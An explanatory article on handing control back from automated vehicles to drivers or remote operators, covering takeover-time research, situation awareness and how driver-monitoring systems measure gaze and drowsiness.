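# Measuring driver and remote-operator attention to speed up takeovers from automated vehicles

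## What is a takeover, and why does attention matter to it?

A takeover is the return of control from a vehicle's automation to a person, who may be in the driver's seat or at a remote station. Takeovers happen because companies have put automated driving on public roads before it can handle every situation there. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in December that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that Ford planned a hands-free system for a $28,350 electric pickup. Both partly automated and driverless cars can run into situations where a person has to step in.

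If that person is looking at a phone, is half asleep or has lost track of the traffic, the takeover may come late or go wrong. The idea behind measuring attention is to use the measurement to speed up takeovers. This idea combines three claims that are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that sensors can measure attention, that the measurement predicts who will respond quickly and correctly, and that takeovers become faster or safer when a vehicle acts on it. For example, a camera could track a driver's eyes perfectly and still predict the driver's response poorly.

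### One takeover, step by step

A car might be travelling on a motorway at 120 km/h, about 33 metres per second. The automation is steering, braking and accelerating while the driver watches a video, which this system allows. A crash ahead has blocked the lane and the automation has no way round it, so the car makes a takeover request (a "transition demand" in UN rules) by sounding a chime, flashing a message and slowing gently.

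The driver first has to notice the signal, then look up from the video, take hold of the wheel and put a foot on the brake. Meanwhile, the driver is trying to understand the scene. The lane ahead is blocked, and the next lane looks free, but a van is coming up in it. The driver has to choose between braking hard and letting the van pass before moving over, and then act on that choice. Several of these steps overlap, and the driver may well be moving a foot to the brake while still looking around.

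Researchers divide this sequence in different ways. Addi (2022), in *Gaze-contingent interfaces*, a master's thesis on warning messages, splits it into three stages: noticing time, which ends when the driver's eyes settle on the warning; hands-on-wheel time, which ends at the first touch of the wheel; and intervention time, which ends at the first steering input. An eye tracker and a sensor in the wheel can time all three. But the scheme has no separate stage for understanding the scene and choosing an action, which happen within the other stages, presumably mostly between touching the wheel and turning it.

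That hidden part is probably where takeovers differ most. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two conventions for when a takeover is complete. Some researchers count it as complete when the driver is physically back at the controls, such as with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the conscious input, partly because earlier experiments had found that the time drivers take to return their hands to the wheel hardly varies between scenarios. Reaching for the wheel may be close to a reflex, and a driver can have both hands on it almost at once without knowing what to do.

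Takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate control action. Published averages come to about 2.7 seconds, or 90 metres at this speed, with a very wide spread. The takeover has to fit within the time budget, the interval between the request and the moment the automation can no longer cope.

### What each level requires of the person

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (automated everywhere a human could drive). The levels that matter for takeovers are 2, 3 and 4. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the whole car, so one trip can include more than one level.

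At Level 2 the automation handles steering and speed, and the driver must supervise it throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to SAE's terms, gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Some time looking away from the road is normal, because people in ordinary cars sample the road well enough to drive competently while also reading signs or tuning the radio (SAE, 2021). This makes it harder to judge from gaze alone whether a Level 2 driver is supervising properly. In the current edition of the standard, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a level describes the role that the design gives to a person, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver.

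The motorway example is Level 3. Under defined conditions the automation does all the driving and the person may do something else, but must take over after a request. This requires receptivity, which SAE distinguishes from monitoring by comparing the request to a fire alarm or a ringing telephone. People notice a telephone ringing without having watched it. SAE also expects the person to respond to an evident fault in the vehicle even when no request comes. A burst tyre that pulls the car to the left counts as evident, but glass falling out of a door mirror does not.

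According to the document SAE published jointly with the standards body ISO, a Level 3 system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after a takeover request. Some Level 3 features can also stop the car safely in favourable circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee this in all the conditions they are designed for.

Level 4 automation must, by definition, be able to reach a safe stop without anyone's help, which makes the person on board a passenger. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety agency, describes the passenger's role as "you ride". A Level 4 car may still prompt someone in the driver's seat to take the wheel, but SAE does not count this as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on whether the person responds.

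### Requests and silent failures

In every case so far except the burst tyre, a signal starts the takeover. Quite often, though, the automation does not handle a hazard and gives no takeover request, which is called a silent failure. In SAE's example of supervising, a driver in a curve sees that adaptive cruise control is not keeping the set gap to the car in front, and brakes. No chime sounds, because the system has not detected the problem.

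In a silent failure the car gives no alarm, which makes every later step of the takeover harder. The driver has to notice from the road or the car's motion that a takeover is necessary. The time available runs from when the hazard appears, and nobody has set its length in advance. Someone watching a video can respond quickly to a good alarm, but has almost no chance of responding in time to a failure visible only through the windscreen, because that requires already watching the road.

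Attention therefore serves different purposes at different levels of automation. A Level 2 driver has to detect failures that the system doesn't announce. SAE's definition of "system failure" excludes a Level 2 feature's momentary lapses when they result from the limits of its design, so a feature that occasionally misses something may be working as intended, with the driver expected to compensate. At Level 3, the automation is supposed to monitor its own performance and the person is allowed to look away, so a safe takeover depends on the takeover request arriving early enough.

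### People outside the vehicle

Driverless vehicles may still have people working with them remotely, in roles that place very different demands on attention.

A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle over a network. In SAE's example, a campus delivery vehicle parks itself after a fault, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard.

A remote assistant provides information the vehicle requests or suggests a course while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops before a large object in its lane. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and clears the vehicle to proceed.

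A remote supervisor watches one or more vehicles and decides when to step in. SAE has no user category called "remote supervisor". BSI (2023), Britain's national standards body, defines remote driving to include monitoring the road from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under this definition, a supervisor who must be able to step in at once counts as driving.

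The remote assistant waits to be called, while the remote supervisor is more like a Level 2 driver who cannot feel the car move and may have several cars to watch.

### Why watching reliable automation is hard

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the classic first statement of the problem, predates these vehicles and discusses process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must then watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, and they are badly placed to do either because they no longer do the rest of the work.

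Watching is hard partly because it takes vigilance, the capacity to keep looking out for a rare event. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But the alarm can also stop working without anyone noticing, which is the same problem of silent failure.

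The half-hour does not necessarily apply to drivers, because a motorway gives them more to look at than a display on which almost nothing changes. But a Level 2 driver has to catch lapses in the automation, and with a good system an hour of traffic may not contain one. Addi applies Mackworth's result to Level 2 driving for this reason. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, also cite evidence that long passive monitoring lowers vigilance and slows the response when automation fails.

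Trust can make monitoring worse. Bainbridge observed that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is understandable, because every uneventful hour is some evidence that the next will be uneventful too, and a person who acts on that evidence will usually be right. People therefore tend to supervise automation less well as it improves. Addi cites video from an on-road study in which drivers using Level 2 features neglected their monitoring and spent more time with the car's screens and controls.

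Forcing people to take part in a task doesn't ensure that they pay attention to it. Plant managers used to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring drivers to touch the steering wheel from time to time seems to have the same weakness, since they can do so while thinking about something else.

The person's knowledge of the situation also fades. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. They used that time mainly to form predictions and decisions they could draw on later. An operator who has to act at once has none of these and must decide on minimal information. Researchers now call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, a concept that Azimi and colleagues trace to Mica Endsley. It consists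 of perceiving what is around the vehicle, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. For the driver on the motorway, that means seeing the van, realising that it is moving faster, and foreseeing that it will soon be alongside. One glance may be enough to see the van, but judging its speed takes longer because the driver has to watch it move.

A plant operator could take half an hour to gain this knowledge, but a driver has only seconds. Bainbridge argued that failures on that timescale need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that a process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Applied strictly, this would rule out a good deal of Level 2 driving. People in ordinary cars do deal with sudden hazards every day, but they are already steering and following the traffic. Bainbridge's complaint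 was that automation leaves its supervisor with a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review that revisited Bainbridge's argument three decades later, concluded that the ironies remained even though machines had become faster and more reliable. Greater reliability could even make them worse, because it can lead people to trust the machines more.

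### Attention, alertness and readiness

Attention, alertness and readiness are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. Attention is where a person's eyes and mind are directed. Alertness is how awake the person is. Readiness is the person's ability to take over correctly and in time at a given moment.

One second after the chime, the driver on the motorway is wide awake, because the film was exciting, and is looking at the road and thinking about it. But the van is now level with the rear door, and the driver has not yet checked the mirror. Steering towards the lane that looks free would cause a collision. The driver is alert and attentive but not yet ready to take over. Two or three seconds later the driver may be ready, although a camera pointed at the face might register little difference beyond a glance to the side.

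Readiness also depends on what the takeover requires. A driver who cannot yet change lanes safely may already be able to brake safely. In a simulator experiment, Azimi and colleagues found that the type of hazard, a pedestrian or a crash scene, affected takeovers more than whether drivers were also holding a conversation or doing a memory task. Attention is only partly visible, since a driver can look straight ahead while thinking hard about something else. Azimi and colleagues note that bodily signals such as heart rate can reveal changes in a driver's state even when outward behaviour stays the same. Engineers cannot observe readiness directly, so they have to infer it from the driver's eyes, signs of wakefulness and the state of the traffic, and they learn whether they were right only when the driver takes over.

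## How long do people need to regain control?

Researchers have timed takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, with average times ranging from under a second to about twenty seconds. Much of that variation comes from what the experimenters asked people to do and how much time they allowed.

The largest collection of these experiments is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times in these studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, participants only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, drivers took about 20 seconds, which isn't worrying because the car had given them a 60-second countdown.

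### What makes takeovers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways, because each has a weakness. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a handheld device. Only one thing differs within a pair, so it is probably the cause of any difference in takeover time, but each comparison uses only 4 to 17 studies. They then looked for correlations across all the averages. This uses far more data but can confuse the effect of one factor with that of another, because Level 3 experiments, for instance, tend to have both longer time budgets and more non-driving tasks. Finally, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant and allows for some experiments producing slower times throughout.

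In the model's reference case, the vehicle is driving at Level 3 or above, and the driver is doing a visual task without holding a device, hears the takeover request, faces an urgent situation and has no other road users to consider. The model's estimated takeover time for this case is 2.15 seconds. The table shows the differences found within experiments beside the model's estimates.

| What changes | Average difference within experiments | Model estimate |
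|---|---|---|
| More time, or less urgency | +1.35 s | from 2.15 s to 3.43 s |
| Driver holds a device | +1.33 s | from 2.15 s to 2.71 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | from 1.95 s to 2.15 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | from 2.15 s to 2.58 s |
| Audible request instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s | from 2.66 s to 2.15 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not in the model |

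The within-experiment figures for sound and traffic come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the rest.

Holding a device delays a takeover much more than watching a film on a fixed screen. The driver has to put the device down, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than perceiving and understanding the takeover request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible. Tasks that only involve listening or thinking had no clear effect on takeover time.

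The type of signal matters mainly because a driver who is reading can miss a light on the dashboard but will usually notice a sound or a vibrating seat. More elaborate signals saved little time. Indicating the hazard's location made almost no difference to the average takeover time, although it might still help a driver choose the right manoeuvre.

Age had no clear effect either, which is surprising because older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests. The experiments that compared age groups included people aged around 20 and around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by getting less absorbed in the non-driving task.

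Readers should be wary of the average takeover times because practice shortens them. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the published times come from people who had taken over a few minutes earlier and expected to do so again. Someone who has owned a Level 3 car for months without a single takeover request has had no such recent practice and has less reason to expect a request. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes them shorter still.

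The experiments may also overestimate takeover times, because nearly all of them took place in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and drivers may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues compare the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which they calculate took only 1.14 seconds on average. But the people in those cars were probably test drivers watching for trouble, which may explain more of the difference than the simulators do. All these figures are for people in the driver's seat; a remote driver also has to wait for the video to arrive.

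### Why the slowest drivers matter

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, so most drivers are fairly close to a typical value and a few take far longer. Those few are most likely to run out of time. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times rises with the mean. Across 397 conditions, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Anything that adds a second to the average takeover will therefore probably add more than a second to the slowest ones.

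In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues put BMW employees in a simulator at 120 km/h, had them do a search task on a screen, and then revealed a crash in their lane. Drivers with a time budget of 5 seconds made their first deliberate steering input after 2.27 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.66. With 7 seconds, the average was 3.65 and the standard deviation 1.33. The average driver steered 1.4 seconds later with the longer budget, but a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have steered 2.7 seconds later, at about 6.3 seconds instead of 3.6. That would have left only 0.7 of the 7 seconds. The groups had only 15 and 13 people, so this is a rough illustration and not an estimate of how many drivers would be that slow.

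Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, complained that researchers had moved away from designing for everybody and were relying on means and medians. The University of Southampton's account of the work, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), advises designers to look at the whole range of times. This seems right, because if a car gives every driver only the average takeover time, a large share of them will not have taken control when it runs out.

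Knowing the spread of takeover times still isn't enough to set a safe time budget. Crashes may depend on very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and experiments with 20 or 30 alert volunteers rarely include one. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot support a general rule about how much time is safe. A group's distribution also can't be used to identify which driver will be slow on a given day.

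### What newer reviews add

Two newer reviews confirm that takeover times vary widely, but they don't establish why. Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis of the National Technical University of Athens pooled 51 studies of Level 2 and 3 automation using meta-regression, which fits an equation to the results of many experiments. Sekadakis's doctoral work, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, gives the equation. Each extra second of time budget adds 0.11 seconds to the average takeover time. Level 3 adds 0.31 seconds compared with Level 2, and a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, subtracts 0.93 seconds.

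Some of its other results contradict the earlier meta-analysis. In the Athens equation, an urgent takeover is 2.32 seconds slower, but Zhang and colleagues found with all three of their methods that urgency made drivers faster. Heavier traffic shortens takeovers by 0.68 seconds per step in the Athens equation but lengthened them in the 2019 analysis. The urgency results may conflict partly because the Athens equation has a separate term for the time budget, so "urgent" may stand for some other feature of the experiments, such as a more difficult event.

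The older results seem more trustworthy on these two points because paired experiments change one thing at a time. A regression across 51 studies can make a peculiarity of a few experiments look like a cause. In the Athens equation, for example, having unequal numbers of men and women among the participants adds 0.90 seconds. The imbalance itself is unlikely to slow individual participants, and more likely the studies with unbalanced groups also differed in other ways.

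Liang and colleagues reviewed how much time cars should give drivers to take over, but did not calculate new pooled effects. Researchers had suggested time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Experiments commonly use 7 seconds, though several of the researchers who tested it considered it too short. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, from the suggested budgets and got an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. By this estimate, drivers need more than twice as long after their first control action as they need to reach it.

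The calculation is crude because the experiments differed in speed, scenario and what counted as a good result. Still, it shows that most of a takeover happens after the measured takeover time ends.

### People use the time they have

Drivers given longer time budgets tend to take longer to take over, but this isn't necessarily an argument against giving them more time. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern using Heikki Summala's distinction, originally drawn for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take over, while drivers a few seconds from a crash grab the wheel right away.

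Drivers given more time take longer to respond, but how much longer varies. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, two more seconds delayed the first braking by about one second and the first steering by 1.4, so drivers kept some of the added time for the manoeuvre itself. Liang and colleagues list another experiment in which the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 with 15. The Athens figure of 0.11 seconds of delay per added second is lower than in Gold's experiment, and would leave drivers with almost nine-tenths of any time added.

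Safety depends on how well drivers use the time. Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 5 seconds rather than 7 decided faster but generally worse. They looked in the mirrors and over their shoulders less often and braked more. Three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group checked the blind spot before changing lanes, so the extra two seconds did not solve the problem. The experimenters had left the middle lane empty, but if another car had been there, some of the drivers who didn't check could have hit it.

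People in the same experiment who drove manually throughout, and met the same crash without any warning, manoeuvred much more gently. Among drivers taking over from automation, accelerations averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds and 5.7 m/s² with 7 seconds, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for the manual drivers. An acceleration close to 7 m/s² means braking or swerving near the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. The difference between the two automated groups could easily be chance, so the evidence that two more seconds made the manoeuvre smoother is weak, much weaker than the evidence that taking over from automation made it rougher.

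In *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, Goodridge, Gonçalves and Arabian (2026) found a similar trade-off with a hands-off Level 2 system. Each of the 37 drivers had to take over when the car in front slowed down, leaving either 3 or 5 seconds until a collision. With less time, drivers responded faster but steered more erratically. In one of their two drives, they also did a memory task, comparing each item they heard with the one two places earlier. The task had no consistent effect on how quickly or how well they took over. Goodridge and colleagues suspect that braking behind a slowing car is so well practised that it takes little thought, and that a lane change might have given a different result.

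Short takeover times can therefore be a sign of danger. NRSO, the Athens university's road-safety observatory, reports that in the 51-study review, shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations produce both quick responses and crashes, so this does not mean that responding slowly is safer. In any one emergency, a driver who acts correctly half a second sooner has half a second more to avoid a crash.

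In a simulator experiment by Sekadakis, drivers whose interface combined visual, audible and touch signals recognised the takeover request sooner than drivers with a basic interface, but then took longer to take over. They also had fewer close encounters with other vehicles, so judging the interface by takeover time alone would have been misleading.

Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve as the time budget grows, but only up to a point, after which they slowly get worse (an inverted U). The decline is mostly in comfort and efficiency, because safety stays roughly level once drivers have enough time. But a very early request may look like a false alarm, and a driver who ignores it is in danger. The curve is a hypothesis drawn from many different studies, and nobody has yet measured its shape. The best time budget presumably depends on the person and the situation. In one study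 older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another found 10 seconds acceptable. Liang and colleagues therefore favour time budgets that adapt to the driver.

### Hands return before awareness does

After a takeover request, drivers recover their gaze, their grip and their understanding of the traffic at very different speeds. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) summarises the averages from Gold's experiment. Drivers looked away from the non-driving task after about 0.5 seconds, put their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and first looked in the side mirror after about 3 seconds. The drivers given 5 seconds to take over braked after 2.06 seconds on average, so many of them had started to act before they knew what was beside them.

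Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath's *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)* accounts for slower drivers by reporting when 90% had completed each step of a takeover. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 took part in a simulator with the automation set to 120 km/h. Some drove manually, some supervised the automation, and others used a tablet to read newspaper articles or play Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to put down. Among highly distracted drivers, 90% had looked at the road after 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7, and had switched the automation off after 7 to 8. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to look at both the mirror and the speedometer.

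These glances came up to 5 seconds later than those of manual drivers in the same situations, and even people who had been supervising the automation were slower than manual drivers. The times may be somewhat longer than they would be in an emergency, because the simulated car stayed in control until the driver switched it off and could brake hard to avoid a collision, and participants knew that it would warn them with time to spare.

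Looking in a mirror is also only a sign that awareness may be returning. Lu tested awareness directly by showing 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's position. Each clip lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going faster than their own car, slower or at the same speed.

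Different parts of the picture came together at different times:

- Which lane the cars were in: no further improvement after 3 seconds.
- How many cars there were: little improvement after 7 seconds.
- Where exactly they were: little improvement after 12 seconds.
- How fast they were going relative to the viewer's car: still improving at 20 seconds.

Eye tracking suggests that people take so long to judge other cars' speeds because they have to find the cars first. In the first few seconds, they divided their gaze about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors, apparently to find the cars. Later they looked at the mirrors less often and may have begun to follow individual cars.

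People were also poor judges of their own awareness. Those who said they had too little time did not do significantly worse than those who said they had enough.

The clip lengths do not translate directly into a time budget. Participants were already looking at the screen when the scene appeared, and had no phone to put down and no car to control, so a real takeover could take longer. On the other hand, they had to remember every car, while a driver who only needs to brake does not need to know exactly where a car two lanes away is. Lu's participants were also mostly men in their twenties.

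In a second experiment, Lu asked 32 people to watch similar clips, some of which ended with a car stopping in their lane, and then choose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. After watching a hazardous scene for 9 seconds, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. By then most people had a reasonable idea of where the cars were, but this was evidently not always enough for a good decision.

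Drivers also need time to spot hidden hazards and control the car smoothly. Lu cites a simulator experiment in which drivers needed at least 8 seconds' notice to spot a possible pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Other simulator work suggests that drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds to regain fully stable control of the car.

### From seconds to metres

In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers had a 10-second budget and took over in 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5. The experiment was run at 100 km/h, but its times can serve for an example in which the car travels at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, and holds that speed until the driver acts.

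With a 10-second budget, the blocked lane is 333 metres away. The median driver travels 117 metres before doing anything and has 217 left. To stop in distance *d* from speed *v*, a car must slow at *v*²/(2*d*), which for the median driver is about 2.6 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop. The slowest driver travels 223 metres, has 110 left, and must brake hard, at about 5 m/s², which the driver behind may not be ready for.

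With a time budget of 7 seconds, the lane is blocked 233 metres ahead. The median driver can still stop by braking at 4.8 m/s², but the slowest would have only 10 metres left, far too little to stop. In practice that driver would probably act sooner, since people hurry when they have less time, but would then be more likely to skip the mirrors. In the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, it took 12 to 15 seconds before 90% of the highly distracted drivers had looked at the mirror and the speedometer. The car would travel 400 to 500 metres in that time.

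## How is attention measured?

A car must measure something about its driver to adapt a warning or a time budget to them. Sensors measure attention only indirectly, by recording physical signs that tend to vary with it, such as force on the steering wheel, gaze direction or how far the eyelids have dropped. Software then infers the driver's state from those signs.

### What the sensors register

| Sensor | What it registers | Where it is in use |
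|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor in the steering | Turning force on the wheel | Production cars |
| Capacitive wheel rim | Touch | Production cars |
| Steering-angle sensor and lane camera | Steering corrections, drift within the lane | Production cars, mainly for drowsiness |
| Infrared camera facing the driver | Head position, gaze direction, eyelid opening | Production cars |
| Eye-tracking glasses or cap | Gaze direction, eyelid opening | Simulators and test tracks |
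| Heart-rate and skin-conductance sensors | Heartbeat, sweating | Mostly laboratories |
| Electrodes on the head (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain | Mostly laboratories |

The earliest production systems inferred the driver's state from how the car moved. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for a British government agency, describes a Volvo system from 2007 that used a forward-facing camera to detect the wandering typical of a tired driver. Mercedes-Benz introduced a system in 2009 that analysed steering movements together with more than 70 other inputs, including crosswinds and how often the driver used the switches. These methods only work when a human is steering. At Level 2 the automation steers, so steering patterns reveal little about the person supervising it.

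Many Level 2 cars check for hands on the wheel. A torque sensor detects the small forces a hand applies, and a capacitive sensor in the rim detects touch. Neither measures where the driver is looking, and people have defeated some of these systems by attaching weights to the wheel.

An infrared camera gives more direct evidence of attention. It works in the dark, and its images show head position, gaze direction and eyelid opening. Head position is the crudest measure of the three, because a driver can read a phone in their lap while barely moving their head. Even a perfect gaze measurement would not reveal that a driver's mind is wandering, or that they have looked straight at a hazard without taking it in.

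Deans and colleagues say signals from the body can in principle reveal drowsiness earlier than a camera can, but few people would wear electrodes on their head for everyday driving. Wristbands and smart watches are more practical, though nobody knows how accurate they would be outside the laboratory. *Mind the road* used a new mobile EEG sensor during automated and manual driving in a simulator. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, fitted 34 people with skin-conductance, heartbeat and wrist-movement sensors, but their analysis of attention relied on eye-tracking glasses.

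### Steering-wheel sensors against cameras

The clearest comparison of the two production methods is now several years old. For AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), researchers from the American motoring organisation drove four Level 2 cars on a toll road in California. A Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester monitored the driver with infrared cameras, while a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3 relied on the steering wheel. (The Tesla had a cabin camera but did not use it for this purpose at the time.)

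Four researchers took turns pretending to be distracted while a colleague in the passenger seat watched the road. They took their hands off the wheel and either looked down without lowering their heads, or turned both head and eyes towards the centre console. When the car alerted them, they looked up and held the wheel for about five seconds before starting again. They repeated this for ten minutes at a time, by day and by night.

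The camera systems gave an alert after 5 to 8 seconds on average. The steering-wheel systems took about 50 seconds longer, enough for a car at 120 km/h to travel another 1.7 kilometres. The Tesla's alerts came after 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai's varied from under 20 seconds to about two minutes.

If anything, the comparison favored the steering-wheel systems, because the drivers had let go of the wheel. A driver looking at a phone with one hand resting on the rim might get no alert from these systems. The test was also easy for the camera systems, because it involved only four researchers, who held a fixed pose.

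Carmakers have since moved towards cameras, partly because the EU now requires new cars to warn visually distracted drivers. Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that camera systems had improved greatly in the previous two or three years. But the review found no published accuracy results from a standardised test for any system on the market, so buyers can learn that a car passed its approval test but not how it compares with other cars. No newer test has repeated AAA's comparison with current cars in a way that shows how far the gap has closed.

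### From image to verdict

When the driver of a Level 2 car glances down at a phone beside the gear lever, the software has to turn a stream of infrared images into a judgement about that glance, in roughly five steps.

Eye-tracking software first finds the face in the picture and locates the eyes. It then estimates the direction of gaze from the angle of the head and the position of the eyes in it. Raw estimates jitter, so the software smooths them. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher's *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms* used an eye tracker that measured gaze 42 times a second and averaged it over 300 milliseconds. The tracker started a new average whenever the gaze direction jumped by more than 10 degrees, so that a quick look at the phone wouldn't be smoothed into a slow drift.

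When some systems can't see the driver's eyes, they use head direction instead. In Kircher and colleagues' version, the driver counts as attentive while the nose points within a 90-degree circle ahead and no more than 22.5 degrees downwards. This method detects a driver who turns to talk to a passenger, but misses one who lowers only their eyes. The Subaru in AAA's test could track eyes, but it still alerted the driver about four seconds sooner when the head turned as well.

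The third step assigns the gaze to a zone. Using a three-dimensional model of the cabin, the software extends a line from the eyes in the direction of gaze and finds which surface it meets, such as the windscreen, a mirror, the instrument cluster or the centre screen. Researchers can choose how finely to divide the zones. Cai and colleagues began with ten, then merged them into four because they mainly wanted to know whether people were looking outside or at the tablet.

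Small errors in measuring gaze matter most at the edges of zones. Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher found, in *Considerations When Calculating Percent Road Centre from Eye Movement Data*, that the area counted as the middle of the road overlapped the rear-view mirror for three of seven drivers, probably because the eye tracker's calibration had drifted. For one of them, nearly 10% of the gaze counted as on the road was directed at the mirror. The car in that study had two cameras. Carmakers prefer one because it costs less, but a single camera makes it difficult to locate gaze in three dimensions. The top of the steering column is a promising place for the camera, but the camera moves whenever the driver adjusts the height of the wheel.

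In the fourth step, the software applies a time rule, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road, so a single frame of a driver looking down means very little. In the last step, it classifies the driver as attentive or inattentive, often with exceptions. Subaru's system, for instance, suspends its distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, because drivers should look sideways when changing lanes.

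### Percent road centre

Instead of judging individual glances, software can summarise where the driver has been looking over a period. The simplest summary is percent road centre (PRC):

PRC = 100 × (gaze samples inside the road-centre circle) / (all valid gaze samples in the period)

The circle has a radius of 8 degrees around the direction in which the driver looks most often. Thirty metres ahead, it extends about four metres to either side, which covers the lane ahead and part of the lanes next to it. At 42 samples a second, a four-second period contains 168 samples. If 118 fall inside the circle, PRC is 70%.

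A low PRC suggests that the driver is looking at something other than the road. A very high PRC can also indicate distraction, because people absorbed in thought or conversation tend to stare straight ahead. Trent Victor, who introduced the measure, treated a PRC below 58% over one minute as a sign of visual distraction and one above 92% as a sign of mental distraction.

These thresholds do not carry over to other versions of PRC. Victor reported 70 to 80% for attentive drivers, but Ahlstrom and colleagues found an average of 44% across ordinary trips, with individual drivers ranging from 28 to 57%. Counting only fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, lowered the average to 36%. Ahlstrom and colleagues calculated PRC over four seconds, while Victor used a minute and, in some of his work, a 10-degree circle. A carmaker that copied the 58% threshold but not the rest of the method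 could class ordinary driving as distraction.

### PERCLOS

PERCLOS measures drowsiness. It is the percentage of time that the eyes are mostly closed, usually meaning that the lids cover more than 80% of the opening:

PERCLOS = 100 × (frames with the eyes more than 80% closed) / (all frames in the period)

At 60 frames a second, one minute contains 3,600 frames. If the eyes are mostly closed in 540 of them, PERCLOS is 15%.

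Walter Wierwille and colleagues established PERCLOS in 1994. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) reviews the evidence since then. In a 1998 experiment that kept ten people awake for 42 hours, PERCLOS tracked their lapses on a reaction-time test better than blinks or brain activity did. In most later experiments, it rose with lack of sleep, both in simulators and on real roads.

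However, researchers calculate it in many ways. Some count the eye as closed when it is less than 20% open, others at 25 or 30%. Some leave out ordinary blinks, using cut-offs from 250 to 500 milliseconds, and others include them. *Evaluation of a Fatigue Detector Using Eye Closure-Associated Indicators*, a simulator study of truck drivers, counted the eye as closed when the lid covered 75% of the pupil, with a tolerance of about five points because the angle of the face makes the exact coverage hard to judge.

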